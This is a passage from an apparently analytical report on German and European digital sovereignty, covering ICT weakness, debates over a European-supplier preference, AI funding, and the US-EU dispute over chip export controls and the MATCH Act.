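The Munich economic research institute ifo doubts that Germany is ready for any of these strategies. Its researcher Oliver Falck says the high-tech sector is too small, public administration too little digitalised and the education system too slow to adapt. Berliner Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel in Berlin* gives the institute's figures. Information and communication technology (ICT) contributes only 4.6 percent of German value added, which puts the country in the lower middle of the EU. In 2025 Germany imported $11 billion more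 in ICT services than it exported, and according to ifo no other EU country depends more on foreign suppliers in this field. Forty percent of eighth-graders do not reach the second level of computer skills.

These are good reasons to doubt the timetable. Even if the government funded new data centres immediately, today's eighth-graders would still be too young to work at the country's AI start-ups in eighteen months. The figures are a weaker argument against the plan as a whole, because a country with a small technology sector has more reason to expand it.

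### The quarrel over "Made in Europe"

Macron and Merz disagreed at the 2025 Berlin summit about rules that favour European suppliers. Members of Merz's government have used the phrase "made with Europe" for an approach that would also include companies from friendly countries.

French and German interests explain much of this. France has Mistral, which would gain most from guaranteed public orders. Germany has more to fear if Washington responds to a preference for European products with tariffs. It also has industrial companies that want the best available model, wherever it comes from, and such a preference raises their costs if the European product is worse.

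Whether Aleph Alpha counts as a European supplier depends on the definition. A rule that counted only European-owned companies would probably exclude it, because Cohere now owns it, even if engineers in Heidelberg did the work and the data stayed in Germany. It could qualify under a rule based on where a supplier develops and runs its product, but so might an American company with a large enough office and data centre in Frankfurt. The Commission's proposed cloud law is meant to address this with four levels of sovereignty, which require more European control for more sensitive uses.

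In practice, Berlin is closer to the French position than its rhetoric suggests. The task force wants the state to act as an "anchor customer" that places early and reliable orders with European AI suppliers so that they can grow. North Rhine-Westphalia did this when it decided to replace Palantir with Celonis, although no European law required it. Germany prefers to decide case by case rather than bind itself. This avoids an open conflict with Washington, but it means that Mistral or a German start-up cannot point investors to a lasting preference for European suppliers.

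Beckedahl would instead start by enforcing the existing laws against digital market power. This would cost the state little and help competitors of any nationality. It would also be the surest way to provoke the US government, which has threatened tariffs over this kind of enforcement.

### How much independence the money can buy

Before the digital summit, Wildberger again described sovereignty as freedom of choice and said he still wanted to live in a world of partnerships. By that standard, partial independence is affordable but complete independence is not. Merz has said that he does not want autarky.

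The cheapest part is protection against a sudden cut-off. A chip already installed in Munich keeps working if the United States stops exporting new ones, and so does a downloaded open model. A hospital with a tested open model on Telekom's computers could keep working on the day its American supplier had to close its account. The open model would be weaker than the one it lost, but that may hardly matter for letters, forms and summaries of patients' files. Germany can achieve this with projects of the size it already funds, if users prepare the switch in advance.

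The protection would weaken as chips failed and newer models needed more computing power. It would also help least in cybersecurity, where attackers may have newer models than defenders.

The German government has announced too little money for the country to develop its own frontier models. Germany could easily afford a single training run, which might cost a few hundred million euros. But a laboratory has to repeat such runs, pay for failed experiments and sought-after researchers, and serve its customers, and it has to spend more and more to keep up with competitors. A motion in the Bundestag calls for at least €100 billion for AI and the necessary infrastructure through the EU's next long-term budget. Spread over that budget's seven years, this would be about €14 billion a year for the whole Union. It could support one or two serious European laboratories, especially if private investors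 added to it, but it would still be a small fraction of what American companies spend.

The money for the more modest goal is not secure either. Heumann warns that most of the digital ministry's budget comes from the special fund, and that the ministry and its projects will face a sudden drop in funding when the fund runs out. Data centres need new chips every few years, so Germany would then have to pay for them from its ordinary budget.

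## China and chip export controls

The American chips in German data centres are made with European machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, and it uses optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The US government wants to deny China the best AI chips and the means of making them. It can restrict the chips largely alone because American companies such as Nvidia design them, but it needs help from the Netherlands and, to some extent, Germany to restrict the machines.

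### How the controls work

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller details. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, while older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres, according to heise online's *ASML darf DUV-Lithografie-Systeme nicht mehr uneingeschränkt verkaufen*. Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China* reports that an EUV machine can cost around $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts.

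The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023, after American pressure, it began requiring licences for the best DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers have since bought large numbers of DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that they now have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei, but industry insiders think only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. The controls have made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but China can still make them.

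Under its "foreign direct product rule", the United States can also control items that foreign companies produce with American technology or software. The Biden administration reportedly proposed using this rule against the Netherlands, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Washington also pressed European governments to control components of ASML's machines, which would have affected Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF.

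### From the diffusion rule to chip sales to China

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers. Germany was in the top tier, whose members could buy American AI chips with few restrictions. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states were in the middle tier, with stricter licensing and limits on quantities. China and other rivals were in the bottom tier. A company buying chips for data centres in Leipzig and Warsaw would have faced stricter rules for the one in Warsaw.

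The Biden administration said it had assigned countries to tiers under the AI Diffusion Rule according to how well each could prevent chip smuggling. EU leaders feared that placing member states in different tiers would undermine the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely between them. The Trump administration did not mention the transatlantic relationship when it withdrew the rule in May 2025. The withdrawal ended Germany's privileged position, but it also ended the rule's unequal treatment of EU members.

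Policy on China changed several times in the following months. The events of 2025 in the table come from Calcara and Meyers.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, reportedly for a 15 percent fee |
| September 2025 | Extended controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its export blacklist |
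| October 2025 | Suspended that extension after Trump met Xi Jinping; China suspended new controls on rare earths |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, about six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25 percent fee |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, to make allies match American controls on chipmaking machines |

The US government sells export licences for a percentage of revenue, which makes it hard for allies to follow its lead when it asks them to give up revenue for security. Trump also said in November 2025 that only American companies would get Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Deutsche Telekom was counting on Blackwell chips for its Munich data centre.

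### The MATCH Act

Congress has since tried to take the decision away from the president. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would bar companies from selling or servicing "chokepoint" tools, meaning essential machines that China cannot build itself, anywhere in China except in factories under American or allied control. The main example is DUV immersion machines. Five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei, would face wider restrictions.

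Under the bill, American diplomats would first ask allies to adopt the same controls. If an ally made no progress within 150 days, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. The sponsors softened the bill in April, dropping a country-wide ban on one kind of etching equipment, according to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware. Hindustan Times reports that allies would now have eight months.

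The stated purpose of the original U.S. House text of the *MATCH Act* (2026) is to restrict chipmaking equipment "and components therefor". Zeiss's optics and Trumpf's lasers are components, so both companies could face direct restrictions as well as losing orders from ASML.

The bill gained support in November 2026, when the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to how American chips reach China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes two companion bills: the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three bills into the annual defence bill.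 Congress still has to vote, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Germany opposes the MATCH Act, a US bill on chip export controls. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that Zeiss warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies. According to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič shared the American aim of preventing dangerous uses of the technology but said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. Fakti.bg's *EU opposes US over chip exports* reports that the Dutch prime minister intends to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit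 in mid-December.

### Do Europeans benefit without sharing the cost?

Ricketts complains that allied companies "backfill" by selling China the tools that American companies are barred from selling. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the United States has borne the costs of the controls while foreign suppliers could "free ride". On this view, Europeans benefit from the security of a weaker Chinese chip industry while taking the orders that Americans gave up.

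ASML's sales offer some support for Congress's objections. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 percent of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, though China's share of its total revenue was down to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Šefčovič's reply that European controls have no loopholes does not address Congress's main objection, which is to sales that Dutch law allows.

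But American toolmakers still sell to China too, and one of them, Applied Materials, earns a larger share of its revenue there than ASML does. Calcara and Meyers note that Washington regularly licensed some American toolmakers to sell to China while the Dutch applied strict controls to ASML, which made some European officials suspect an industrial policy in disguise. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The American complaint is fair about DUV machines, but the controls have cost Europeans money too.

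Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis objected that Washington enforced its principles selectively, since Nvidia was still selling AI chips to China. That objection is now weaker, because Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there and the other two bills would restrict American companies.

It is also uncertain whether the MATCH Act would work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Financial Times that excessive restrictions create desperation and push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. They are much further behind in lithography, where *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critical analysis of the bill by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts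 domestic production at about 1 percent of China's needs. The ban on servicing would probably hurt more than the ban on sales, because Chinese factories have stockpiled machines but still need ASML to maintain them.

### What Germany has to weigh

American politicians of both parties describe chips as part of a contest with China. Ricketts puts them "at the heart of the technology competition with Communist China". German governments have more often treated China as a difficult customer and supplier. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, found that Germany was reluctant to accept ever more American requests because it wanted to protect its companies' sales and avoid retaliation. China was an important market and production site for Zeiss and Trumpf.

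Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, took about 40 companies with her to China in May 2026. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, she asked for fair competition, less overcapacity and access to critical raw materials. Table.Media's *Reiche in China* (2026) concluded that Berlin still lacked a clear strategy. Germany's dependence on China has grown. China's share of German imports of lithium-ion batteries rose from just under half to about two thirds within two years, and its share of imported antibiotics from 65 to 73 percent.

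The case of a small German company shows how China can use such dependence. In July 2026 Beijing put Sindlhauser Materials, a coatings firm in ASML's supply chain, on its export control list. The firm relies almost entirely on Chinese rare earths and critical minerals. Berlin and Bavaria helped it look for other suppliers and ways to recycle materials, but by October it was at risk of closing within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. The EU was discussing whether to lift its sanctions on a Chinese firm in exchange.

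China was apparently retaliating for EU sanctions over Russia's war, not for chip controls. But the case helps explain why a German minister might hesitate to tighten controls on Washington's behalf.

Germany has been stricter with Chinese AI services that handle Germans' data. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She found that DeepSeek was transferring users' data to China without showing that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. She made the report under the Digital Services Act, which the Trump administration attacks as a tool for targeting American companies.

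Kamp objected to DeepSeek's app. A German company can run one of DeepSeek's open models on its own computers without sending any data to China. American chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can build, whereas Kamp was enforcing limits on what DeepSeek could do with people's data in Germany.

Berlin now also has to consider its dependence on the United States, especially since the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Even so, the EU signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands as members too.

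Joining Pax Silica was controversial. France wanted to know how the grouping would fit with the G7, and some governments feared that Washington would use it to divide the member states, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that supporters think Europe can shape the rules from inside, since it makes too few advanced chips to act alone, while critics think it has tied itself to an American system of technology and export controls. The dispute over the MATCH Act supports the critics on one point, because membership has not protected the Netherlands or Germany from the threat of unilateral controls, though neither government gave up its right to object.

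### What blocks closer cooperation

Calcara and Meyers identify three obstacles: American policy is unpredictable, EU countries disagree about China, and Washington gives too little weight to its allies' interests. They wrote in April 2026, when Sweden and Greece were the only EU members in Pax Silica, and thought a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible. The EU signed two months later, which shows that it can at least join an American initiative, although a declaration on supply chains requires much less of its members than common export controls would.

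Germany and the Netherlands oppose the MATCH Act, even though a law with fixed deadlines would be more predictable than a president who bans a chip in April and permits it in July. The law would also give European leaders less reason to fear that Trump might trade the controls away in a deal with Xi. But the two countries object mainly to who decides on the controls (the third obstacle), and greater consistency in Washington would not remove that objection.

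Europe's divisions remain a serious problem. Six governments agreed on 30 November that they disliked an American bill, but agreeing on what ASML or Zeiss may sell is harder. Member states control their own exports, so the Commission cannot offer Washington a common European policy. The Netherlands can impose controls beyond those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement that includes Russia, although CSIS says it cannot. It did so in 2023 with a national list, and Germany has one too.

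Calcara and Meyers cite the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as evidence that cooperation is possible. The EU and the United States drew up a common list of restricted goods and aligned their sanctions. But the two sides agreed about the threat from Russia, and Germany does not share Washington's view of the threat from China.

### Why legacy chips may be easier ground

Calcara and Meyers recommend starting with "legacy" chips, the older kinds used in cars, household appliances and industrial machines. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, a common type. If it floods the market with cheap ones, it could drive American and European manufacturers out of business and leave their customers dependent on China. Germany would gain from preventing this, since it has about 30 percent of Europe's wafer-processing capacity, according to the *Mikroelektronik-Strategie*,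 a draft by its research and economics ministries (BMFTR and BMWE).

German and American interests are closer on older chips than on AI chips, but German interests are split. A chipmaker in Dresden wants protection from cheap Chinese competitors, while a carmaker in Stuttgart may prefer to buy from them. Carmakers also have reason to fear a sudden break with Chinese suppliers. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of older chips, in autumn 2025, China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

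Policymakers also cannot neatly separate legacy chips from AI chips, because manufacturers use DUV machines to make both. The MATCH Act would stop China from expanding its production of 28-nanometre chips. That would reduce the glut that Calcara and Meyers worry about, but it could also raise prices for German industry.

Washington has made a joint approach harder by accusing the EU itself of excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed new tariffs in November for that reason. Šefčovič answered that Europe is among the economies hurt most by overcapacity. If Washington accepted that, the two sides could coordinate tariffs on Chinese chips or agree to buy from each other's factories.

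Calcara and Meyers also propose a small, informal group of officials to share information about smuggled AI chips. Germany could take part without adopting the American view of China. The group would need experienced American officials, but CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has lost many of them and cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments.
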